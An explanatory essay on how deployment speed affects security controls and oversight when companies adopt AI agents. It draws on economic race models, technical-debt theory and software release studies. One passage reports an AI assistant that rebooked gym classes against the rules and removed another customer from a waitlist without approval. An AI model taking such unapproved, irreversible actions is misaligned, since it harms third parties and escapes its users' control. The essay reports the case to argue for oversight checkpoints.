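# Deployment speed, security and oversight when companies adopt AI

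## What is being traded: speed, security controls and oversight

A company that adopts new software has to decide how many checks to finish before people start using it. Its security staff may want to test the system, restrict what it can access and set up logs of what it does. This takes time, and the managers who paid for the system usually want it sooner. Companies faced this choice with web applications, cloud services and internet-connected devices. They now face it with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps without a person directing each one.

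Suppose a retailer buys an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent has to look up orders, so an engineer connects it to the customer database the quickest way, through an existing administrator account that can read and change every record. The team plans to limit the account to the few fields the agent needs, and to start logging its queries, the month after launch. Until then, the agent can read records it has no use for, anyone who tricks it may be able to read them too, and the company will struggle to find out what happened if something goes wrong. The agent answers emails just as well without these controls, which is a large part of why they are easy to postpone.

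*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and fetch account details, adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received earlier, so it can still perform sensitive account operations that should each have needed a fresh check. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

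### Controls, oversight and autonomy

In the retailer's plan, the access limit and the log are both security controls, meaning measures that prevent, limit or detect harm. A process for installing patches is another. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security control* in terms of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The administrator account puts all three at risk, since whoever directs it can read, alter or delete records. The account is also a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system exposed although its software works as designed.

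Leaving out some controls does more harm than leaving out others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates controls that prevent a failure from controls that detect one under way and limit the damage. It puts logging and identity records in a separate class, as foundations on which the rest depend. For example, an alarm for unusual behaviour needs a record of behaviour, so a retailer that skips logging has no working alarm, even if it installed one.

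Oversight is an organisation's ability to know what a system does, to approve or refuse its actions, and to stop it. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate listed the usual means: live monitoring, alerts, logs, and a way to interrupt or halt the agent. Oversight overlaps with security controls, but a company can have one without much of the other. An agent that can read only three database fields has tight controls, but there is little oversight if nobody reads its replies before they go out. If an agent has an administrator account but a clerk approves each refund, oversight is stronger than the security controls. Rushed deployment could weaken either one without affecting the other, so they are worth examining separately.

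An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person has to approve it. Autonomy depends partly on the company's choices as well as on the model. Reid and colleagues explain that the software that surrounds the model and turns its outputs into actions can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. A small incident in Australia shows what such checkpoints are for. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, had altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

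Whether a rushed team leaves out a security control depends a good deal on the default. A secure default is a protective setting that is on unless someone turns it off. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners describe products that are secure by default as safe to use "out of the box", with little configuration and no extra charge for security features. If the retailer's database had given every new agent an account that could read nothing until someone added permissions, and had logged its queries from the first day, the hurried engineer would have had to do extra work to create the problem. Defaults matter for passwords and access keys too. A long-lived credential stays valid until someone revokes it, so a forgotten one can still be used to gain access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to replace such credentials, before they introduce agents,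 with ones that expire when the job is complete, so that nobody has to remember to revoke them.

### Debt and repair

People who write about postponed work of this kind usually call it debt. The metaphor comes from Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term securities. His team had grown the program from a working prototype and rewritten its mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. The loan is the time a team saves by releasing code that works but is not yet in good order. The interest is every minute the team later spends working with code that is not quite right, and the repayment is a rewrite. A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly, but he warned that unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

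Cunningham was defending incremental growth, not warning against shipping early. He compared the traditional alternative, in which a team works out the program in detail before anyone writes code, to paying the full price up front. He thought borrowing was the better deal in a competitive market, as long as the team repaid the debt.

Later writers broadened the term. According to *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, debt is not limited to first-time code and often results from tension between good engineering practice and other demands on a project. In this broader sense, technical debt is work that a team skips to deliver sooner, which makes later changes slower or riskier until someone does it. The software developer Martin Fowler distinguishes deliberate debt from inadvertent debt, and prudent debt from reckless debt. In *Technical Debt*, he argues that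 the comparison with loans misleads people about timing, because neglecting quality stops saving time after weeks, not months. If he is right, a team that neglects quality to deliver more in a quarter may lose the time it saved before the quarter ends.

Security debt consists of the known weaknesses and missing controls that remain after a system goes into use. The retailer's administrator account is security debt from the first Monday. Security debt differs from Cunningham's debt because its interest is mostly a risk. Programmers deal with the effects of bad code every working day, whereas an account with too much access does no harm on most days and a great deal on a few. Because the harm is rare and falls partly on customers, the company gets much less of a reminder to fix the problem.

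The best-known figures define this debt more narrowly, as software flaws that remain open for more than a year. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), an analysis of 1.6 million applications scanned by the testing company Veracode, found such debt in 82% of organisations, up from 74% a year earlier. Veracode (2026) found it in 48.9% of applications active for at least a year. These figures exclude problems like the retailer's, because a missing log is not a flaw in code. They also don't measure how many of the flaws resulted from rushing to meet a deadline.

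They point to the importance of the repair rate, which is the share of systems lacking a control that gain it in a given period. If a company has 100 agents without logs and fixes 20% of the remaining ones each quarter, 41 still lack logs after a year (100 × 0.8⁴). At 5% a quarter, 81 do. If the company also adds 10 agents without logs every quarter while fixing 20% of the backlog, the backlog settles at 50 (10 ÷ 0.2) and stays there until one of those rates changes. Cyentia reports a similar pattern for software flaws, where detection improves a little each year, the capacity to fix flaws has barely changed, and backlogs grow.

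### Adopting, adopting fast and skipping checks

Three different things can make a company less secure when it takes up a new technology, and people often run them together.

- Adopting it at all. An agent brings tools, data sources and stored memory with it, and each is a new way in for an attacker, however patiently the company proceeds.
- Adopting it fast. Even with every check complete, staff have had less time to learn how the system fails.
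- Skipping checks in order to adopt it fast. This is the retailer's case.

Speed pressure means the deadlines, competition or management demands that push an organisation to deploy a system before its planned checks are finished. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, found two types of definition: a person's feeling that time is short for the task, and a schedule shorter than the project needs. One measure of the second type subtracts the time agreed with the customer from the estimated time, then divides by the estimate. A job that needs ten weeks and gets six scores 40%, as does a project that needs forty months and gets twenty-four, even though that project is not fast. A job that needs three days and gets three scores zero.

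A company can move quickly without pressure or slowly under heavy pressure. It can also leave out controls when it has no deadline, because nobody knew they were needed. This often happens with shadow AI, the tools that employees use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. The organisation never planned any checks for these tools, so nobody dropped them to meet a deadline.

Most of the available research compares organisations that adopted something with organisations that did not. Some invented numbers show why this falls short. Say that adopters suffer 8 incidents a year per 100 companies and non-adopters suffer 4. Assume too, generously, that the two groups are otherwise alike. The gap of 4 is then

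gap = *a* + *p* × *v* + *q* × *s*

where *a* is the harm from careful, unhurried adoption, *v* is the extra harm from speed alone, *s* is the extra harm from skipped checks, and *p* and *q* are the shares of adopters that went fast and that skipped checks. Perhaps adoption accounts for everything (*a* = 4, *v* = *s* = 0). Or perhaps careful adoption adds only 1, speed adds nothing, and skipping checks adds 6 in the half of companies that did it: 1 + ½ × 6 = 4. The data look identical. In the first world a company gains nothing by finishing its checks, and in the second it could avoid most of the damage that way.

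Comparing fast adopters with slow ones has limited value, because the fast group may have skipped more checks or may have had more engineers. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that does not keep logs discovers fewer of its own breaches, which can make its record look better.

### Difference-in-differences

Organisations that adopt a technology usually differed from the others before they adopted it. Economists have a standard method for dealing with this, called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. The classic example is Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants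 in the two states before and after the increase, and calculated the average number of full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers to subtract Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's: 0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 workers per restaurant, or 2.76 before rounding. Pennsylvania's decline serves as an estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the wage rise. New Jersey's change alone would suggest that the higher wage added only 0.6 workers per restaurant, and the later survey alone would show New Jersey slightly behind Pennsylvania.

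The method consists of that substitution, and it rests on an assumption known as parallel trends. The two groups may start at different levels, but their averages must be ones that would have moved in parallel without the change, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Nobody can observe this directly, so Card and Krueger tested it indirectly by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more and so had little reason to react. Employment there fell by about two workers per restaurant, almost the same as in Pennsylvania. The method also needs reliable data. Other economists re-examined the case using payroll records in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, and found that employment changes had varied three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payrolls. Counts of security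 incidents are, if anything, less reliable than counts of restaurant staff.

Parallel trends can fail if a company moves to the cloud in the same year that it doubles in size or hires a new head of security, because the estimated effect of the cloud will then include the effect of the other change. When companies adopt in different years, the usual regression also partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, which distorts the estimate if the effect changes over time. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, recalculated 355 results from 40 papers with two newer methods. The sign flipped in 25% of comparisons with one method and 18% with the other, but the original and new estimates also differed significantly in only 10% and 7%. Disagreement was concentrated partly in designs with no group that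 never adopted, which is a problem for studies of a technology that nearly every company ends up using.

Even a flawless study of this kind measures only the average effect of adoption across careful and careless companies. To isolate the effect of haste, a researcher would need to compare companies rushed by an outside event, such as a legal deadline, with similar companies that adopted the same system at their own pace. To isolate the effect of skipped checks, the researcher would also need to know which checks each company completed.

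### Where the disagreement lies

Three positions compete over what haste does.

- Haste costs security: organisations under pressure put off controls, and the gaps outlast the deadline.
- Speed and security can rise together: the practices that let a team release quickly also let it find and fix weaknesses quickly.
- Liability and defaults matter more than speed: security depends mainly on who pays for a failure and on how products arrive from the supplier.

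People who worry about haste and people who focus on liability first disagree over whether time pressure itself does damage. The first group expects a team on a tight schedule to skip checks it would otherwise have done. The second may reply that a company that bears little of the cost of a breach would have skipped those checks even with another six months.

If pressure does cause damage, it matters a great deal whether anyone repairs it. Cunningham's defence of early release assumes that damage is repaired promptly, and at a high repair rate the retailer's missing log is only a short-lived problem. But the consultancy Deloitte, which found that only 21% of the business and technology leaders it surveyed reported mature governance of agents, argues that adding oversight once an agent is live is likely to be slower and more expensive than designing it in.

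Markets may not close the security gap unaided, because buyers can rarely see whether a product is secure and the victims of a breach are often not the buyers. Customers might still abandon careless suppliers, and insurers might charge those suppliers more. CISA and its partners want manufacturers to take on much of the burden that now falls on customers, including responsibility for settings that customers get wrong.

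Agents may change this trade-off. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work quickly enough for a failure to spread through a system before a person can intervene. At that speed, an agent left without limits or logs for a month can take many more actions than a human employee with the same account. Some of those actions are hard to reverse, and adding a control later does not help the customer who has already lost a place on the waiting list. But AI can also help defenders analyse weaknesses and decide which to fix first, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using it to scan software for them. If AI speeds up repairs more than agents add to the backlog, deploying quickly could do less harm than it did with earlier technologies.

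## The case that haste costs security

In April 2025 the head of information security at the bank JPMorganChase argued in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security (Opet, 2025). He wrote that they often rushed out products without security built in or switched on by default, and that over the previous three years the bank had had to isolate some suppliers after attackers compromised them. He gave the example of an AI service that manages calendars and has permission to read a company's email. The service may save staff a lot of time, but anyone who breaks into it can read the email too.

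Some bank supervisors have similar worries. In 2020 a US regulator penalised Capital One for moving systems to the cloud before it had an effective way to assess the risks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. But Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve (2026) argued in May that supervisory guidance should not be a barrier to banks that want to use new tools.

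Opet has probably seen more incidents than most people, but he is also a customer who wants suppliers to do more of the work. His letter doesn't compare rushed products with unhurried ones. His view also needs an explanation of why a deadline would damage security in particular, rather than just making everything slightly worse.

### How a deadline squeezes out security work

Suppose the retailer's email agent is due to go live on Monday and the team has two weeks of work left. The agent works just as well without a log, so the manager won't notice a missing log unless she asks. If the team has to drop something, it will get into less trouble for dropping the log than for dropping a feature. StickyMinds's *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* quotes a software developer who complained that programmers had to test in their spare time, and that no one "ever got a bad review for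 shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software".

It also matters what people outside the company can see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and an AI developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The report is describing companies that build AI, but the point about hard-to-trace harms can also apply to companies that adopt it, since the retailer's customers can't inspect its database permissions.

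Haste can harm security even when nobody hides anything. If the new agent keeps giving customers the wrong delivery date, the manager will spend her week fixing that instead of working on security. Kuutila and colleagues describe a related idea from psychology called tunnelling, in which people who are short of time favour goals related to the shortage over longer-term ones. Programmers, for example, may choose whatever is quickest to build, regardless of how well it will last. A shortage of time can also make people focus and leave out features nobody needs, which could help security a little because there is less to attack.

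The retailer may find it hard to catch up after the launch. Six months later, other teams have used the agent's administrator account to let it change addresses and issue refunds. Nobody knows exactly which permissions it needs, partly because nobody kept a log. Restricting the account now means testing every function that might break, whereas before launch it would have meant choosing three database fields. Changing supplier gets harder too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that switching becomes costly once AI systems are embedded in workflows, especially when a personalised agent has learned its users' habits. Some controls are still easy to add later, however, and turning on a log is often about as easy six months after launch as it was at the start.

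Exceptions can also set precedents. The team that builds the retailer's next agent will ask why it has to restrict an account when the email team didn't and nothing went wrong. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the account is safe. If the chance of an incident is 2% a month, the retailer will get through a year without one 78% of the time (0.98¹²). But the team's argument is persuasive in a meeting, and each new exception makes the rule look more like a formality.

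There isn't much direct evidence about precedent. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who started with an unsafe choice made more unsafe choices later. But their choice in the previous round predicted little once the researchers accounted for the rival's last choice and the state of the race. The first choice may therefore reflect what sort of player someone is rather than start a habit that grows with each exception.

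The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. If companies behave similarly, an exception at one company may encourage exceptions at its competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so the results need repeating.

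How long the damage lasts should depend on which of these mechanisms is the main problem. If it is distracted managers, security should recover once the system works and they have time for other things. Hospitals that adopted cloud storage showed roughly this pattern for breaches by outsiders. If it is precedent or the cost of changing a live system, the gaps should persist and may grow.

### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

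Robert Austin of Harvard Business School formalized the visibility argument in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), focusing on developers who care about quality but fear that a missed deadline will hurt their careers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his cases, a team that was running late with software for a new manufacturing plant. The developers took a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

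*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model in full. Two developers report to the same manager. On each assignment, a developer has a probability *p* of getting a deadline that nobody could meet with good work. She can then either do the job properly and report a delay, or take a shortcut and finish on time. She doesn't know whether her colleague's deadline is realistic, and the manager can't detect shortcuts.

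Three penalties determine what she does:

- *C* is the damage to her career if she is late while her colleague is on time.
- *Q₁* is the cost to each developer if one of them takes a shortcut, because poor software harms the company's reputation and so reflects on both.
- *Q₂* is the cost to each if both take shortcuts.

Austin assumes that *C* is the largest and *Q₁* the smallest. Basten and colleagues used *C* = 4, *Q₂* = 3 and *Q₁* = 2.

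Suppose the developer has an impossible deadline and expects her colleague to be honest about delays. If she takes a shortcut, she loses 2. If she reports the delay, she loses 4 when her colleague is on time and nothing when her colleague is also late, so her expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that her colleague is late.

| Chance of an impossible deadline (*p*) | Expected cost of reporting the delay | Cost of a shortcut |
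|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2 |

She takes the shortcut below 50% and reports the delay above it, because then her colleague is probably late too and she won't stand out. In general, honesty is worthwhile if *p* is at least 1 − *Q₁*/*C*.

At *p* = 40%, both developers take shortcuts whenever they get an impossible deadline, and each loses an average of 1.44 per assignment. If both reported their delays, each would lose only 0.96. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking shortcuts whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither did.

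This result depends on the manager being unable to see shortcuts. She can tell who is late, so only the late developer loses points for lateness, but both developers lose points for bad software. Suppose code reviews caught enough shortcuts that their author lost one extra point on average. At *p* = 40%, a developer would then lose 3 points for a shortcut and 2.4 for an honest delay, so a developer with an honest colleague would report the delay.

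Managers often add slack to the schedule to protect quality, but in Austin's model this can backfire. If 60% of deadlines are impossible and developers are honest about them, a manager who adds enough slack to cut that to 40% makes lateness unusual again. Developers then go back to hiding it by taking shortcuts, and the share of assignments with shortcuts rises from zero to 40%.

Austin therefore recommends that managers instead set deadlines so aggressive that people miss them all the time and nobody thinks less of them for it. These deadlines keep developers focused. For planning, managers should keep a separate, realistic estimate of when the software will be ready.

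Aggressive deadlines can fail as a remedy when a team already cuts corners. If a developer expects her colleague to take shortcuts, her penalty is at least 4 for reporting a delay and at most 3 for taking a shortcut, however common impossible deadlines are. Austin expects developers to settle on honesty once it is sustainable, because both are then better off. In laboratory tests with students, Basten and colleagues found fewer shortcuts when 90% of deadlines were impossible than when 40% were, but shortcuts didn't suddenly disappear at 50%. Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) raises the more basic objection that nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties or of *p*, so a manager can't tell which side of the threshold her team is on.

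The two developers could as easily be two department heads who each have to launch an AI agent by the end of the quarter. The board can see who launched but not who restricted the agent's account. Austin's model gives good reason to expect hidden shortcuts here, but it doesn't show that more pressure always means less security. It also gives companies reason to worry about how they treat a manager who asks for another month, perhaps more than about the date itself. Austin's remedy is less useful when a law or public announcement sets the date, because the company can't decide that missing it is harmless.

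### Racing to the precipice

Economists and philosophers who study technology races say the pressure to hurry comes from competition between organisations rather than from within them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure among teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is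 1.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *es*, so the expected gain is *esε*/*µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams reduce safety until gain and loss are equal, at

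*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or choose full safety if that number is above 1. With more rivals, a team has less to lose by being reckless, because it would probably have lost the race anyway. A large *µ* makes the race safer, since skill then decides the outcome and skimping gains little.

With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
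| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information makes things worse in their model. If everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up could catch up only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it doesn't try. A leader with a close rival therefore takes enormous risks that it might not take if it didn't know the rival was close.

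Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two (a 4.0% risk against 4.7%). Emery-Xu and colleagues, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about rivals can raise or lower risk, since states that discover they are far apart may compete less.

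Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more rivals means more haste, using a different model. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed.

The danger also depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond when another slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each keep developing or stop for good, and each can see what the other has done. A firm that stops once the danger is high enough knows that its rival will notice and stop too, which makes stopping attractive. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

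### Why companies that adopt AI are in a different race

Two retailers that install email agents are not much like the two laboratories in this model, partly because they are not competing for a single prize. A retailer that installs its agent six months late still saves staff time from then on. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that even the race to develop AI has no finish line, that knowledge leaks to competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect an early leader.

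An early adopter may still gain something. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum describes a firm that can profit at its rival's expense by adopting first, but may pay less to install the technology if it waits. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms can end up adopting late if the gain from going first is small enough. The pressure to adopt early therefore depends on the market. A bank whose customers rarely switch should feel less of it than an online shop whose customers compare it with competitors every time they buy.

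Enmity is probably low too. A retailer would much rather see a competitor's chatbot succeed than have its own customer records stolen. If *e* is 0.1 and *µ* is 2, and nobody knows anyone's capability, the formula gives full safety with up to 20 teams.

The harm also falls on different people. In the race model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the team that caused it. A breach at one retailer leaves the others in business and may bring them customers. Because the people whose records leaked bear some of the harm, a retailer may skimp on security even without a rival. Opet points out, however, that companies now depend on a small number of software providers, so an attack on one provider can quickly reach its customers.

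Finally, adopters can usually change their minds. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw an AI product that turns out to be unsafe. In their model, competition sometimes makes firms rush to deploy, but it can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. Adopters can wait too. If a competitor's agent starts refunding the wrong people, the retailer finds out at no cost to itself.

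The part about rivals reacting to each other carries over to adopters, and their reactions depend on what they can see. A retailer knows when its competitor has launched an agent, but not whether the competitor finished its checks or postponed a different launch to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, companies hardly ever learn that a rival has slowed down. That is a reason to expect some racing even where the prize is modest. But Austin's model seems the better guide to adopters, since it requires only a visible deadline, invisible shortcuts and someone who is afraid of looking slow.

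### Harm and repair

Even if deadlines produce shortcuts, it doesn't follow that those shortcuts weaken security much. Both models assume that they do harm: Austin makes every shortcut at least somewhat harmful, and Armstrong and colleagues make the chance of disaster rise one for one as safety falls. Real checks vary much more in how much they matter. Under a deadline, the retailer might skip the limit on the agent's account, or it might skip a third review of a document that two people have already read. Both checks were planned, but only skipping the account limit lets an attacker read the whole customer database. The plant that shut down is a good example of an expensive shortcut, but Austin had reason to tell that story because the software failed, and would have had little reason to describe a shortcut that never mattered.

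Most of the high-quality studies that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed report higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Lower quality can mean a badly placed button as well as an unsecured database, so these findings are only indirect evidence about security.

The models also leave out repair. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and can't revise it, and Austin's developers never go back to fix a shortcut. Companies do fix security gaps after launch, but at very different speeds. If a company repairs 20% of its open gaps each quarter, the average gap lasts five quarters. At 5%, it lasts 20 quarters. If the risk stays constant while a gap is open, a rushed launch that leaves the same gaps in both companies could do four times as much damage in the slower one.

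Those who believe that haste weakens security have a reason to expect slow repair, because the pressure continues after launch. A missing log is as easy to overlook in month seven as in week one, and by then the team has another feature due. On the other hand, a team that has launched knows what its agent actually does, so it can more easily decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Its first minor incident may also get the manager's attention when no plan did. The models can't settle how quickly repair happens, because they don't cover what follows the decision to cut corners.

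## The case that speed and security can rise together

Many software engineers think a team becomes safer by releasing more often. They believe every system has weaknesses at launch, however long the team waited, so they care most about the team's ability to find and fix them quickly. The models of hidden shortcuts and technology races leave out this repair work.

Suppose the retailer makes 50 changes to its email agent over a quarter. If it releases them all at once and the agent starts sending replies to the wrong customers, the cause could be any one of the changes or a clash between any of the 1,225 possible pairs. To undo the fault quickly, the team has to withdraw all 50. If the retailer releases each change separately, the latest one is the most likely cause of a new fault, and the team can reverse it without touching the rest. Colleagues can also check a ten-line change more carefully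 than a ten-thousand-line one.

Nobody can work through a long manual checklist several times a day, so teams with frequent releases have software run the checks. This makes it harder to cut corners. Austin's developers took shortcuts because their manager couldn't see the shortcuts. If the release software rejects any agent that uses an administrator account, the retailer's engineer has to switch off the check to release one, and her manager can see that she did.

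A team that releases every day is also well practiced at releasing when it needs to fix something urgently, while a company that releases once a quarter would have to improvise. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once released a fix less than 21 hours after a contestant at a hacking competition broke into the browser. Undoing a change can stop an AI agent from sending more customer records to strangers, but it doesn't get back the records already sent.

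### Fast teams and stable teams

The best-known evidence for this view comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who work in software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It measures two things:

- Throughput: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment.
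- Instability: the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

DORA sorted respondents into seven types of team. Two types, which together included 40% of respondents, had both high throughput and low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth".

The survey shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team would stay stable if it sped up. Another 15% of respondents belonged to stable teams that did good work but released more slowly, so stability doesn't require speed.

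Stability is also a poor measure of security. The retailer's agent would count as a successful deployment despite its administrator account, because it answers emails and needs no urgent fixes.

### Known flaws in borrowed code

Studies of software packages measure security more directly. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, which programmers call dependencies. When someone finds a flaw in a package, its maintainers usually release a corrected version, but a program that uses the package stays vulnerable until its own developers adopt that version.

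*Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a random sample of 10,000 packages from Maven, a large collection of mostly Java software, covering more than 203,000 releases and 1.7 million links to dependencies. Packages with fewer than two releases a year had an average of 20 publicly known flaws in their dependencies, while those with more than ten had fewer than five. The correlation between release speed and known flaws was −0.50, so release speed accounts for about a quarter of the variation in flaws. Packages that released more often also had more up-to-date dependencies, with a correlation of −0.42 between release speed and how outdated the dependencies were.

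These are simple correlations, and a package's age could explain part of them. A package abandoned in 2014 has few releases a year, and people have had a decade to find flaws in the old code it relies on. Shafin and colleagues did not adjust for age. They also note that company policies and resources, which they did not study, affect how developers manage releases and dependencies.

Team skill is a bigger problem. Suppose half of all teams are skilled, release 20 times a year and have 5 known flaws, while the other half are struggling, release twice a year and have 20 known flaws. Release speed then predicts flaws perfectly, even if it has no effect on them. In that case, a struggling team made to release 20 times a year would still have 20 flaws.

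*Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) tracked 458 security flaws in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and 201,027 packages that relied on the flawed code. Maintainers released a fix an average of 1.17 days after a flaw became public, but dependent packages took an average of 192.5 days to adopt it.

More than half of the packages adopted the fix the same day, often because their settings let npm install new versions automatically. About 36% took more than a day, and for the overall average to reach 192.5 days, those packages must have taken about 17 months on average. Some had still not adopted the fix when the data ended in January 2020. In this case at least, most of the exposure came from packages that were slow to adopt fixes that already existed.

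Javan Jafari and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict which packages would adopt a fix within two days and which would take more than two weeks. Packages that released more often were more likely to adopt a fix quickly, but the benefit levelled off at about one release every four months. The researchers suggest that this pace may be enough to tell a maintained package from an abandoned one. They add that few packages release much faster, so the model had little data on those that do. If the first explanation is right, a company gains a lot by maintaining its software regularly and not much more by releasing every day.

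### Firefox at two speeds

Firefox allows a comparison of release speeds within one organisation. As Clark, Collis and colleagues describe in *Moving Targets* (2014), Mozilla switched in 2011 to releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks. From January 2012 it also offered organisations an extended version that got security patches but no new features for about a year at a time. Mozilla's engineers wrote both from the same starting code, so differences in skill can't explain much of any difference in security between them.

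| | Rapid releases | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines of code added per release | 290,000 | 4,700 |
| Disclosed flaws over the same period | 465 | 420 |

The rapid releases had only 11% more flaws than the extended version, despite adding about 60 times as much code each time. Of their 465 flaws, 420 also affected the extended version, so those flaws were in older code that the two shared. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and that frequent changes keep forcing them to start over.

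The result is probably somewhat too favourable to rapid release, because flaws take time to surface. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2013, and fewer than half of the flaws that originated in rapid-release code became known while the version that introduced them was current. The extended version also received the accumulated new features about once a year, so it was not a purely slow-release version of Firefox. Rapid release looks worse in a comparison with Mozilla's own past. People disclosed an average of 22 flaws every six weeks in the two years before the switch and 30 afterwards, although the numbers varied a lot between periods. Still, these figures are weak evidence that rapid release did serious harm to Firefox's security.

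### Releasing often without rushing

People who worry about haste can reply that Firefox's releases were never very rushed. New code spent six weeks in development, six weeks being stabilised and six weeks in public testing before it reached ordinary users. Code used to spend up to two years in testing, so 18 weeks was a big reduction, but Mozilla had planned those 18 weeks and the code went through all of them. A company that releases every six weeks may therefore skip fewer planned checks than one that releases once a year.

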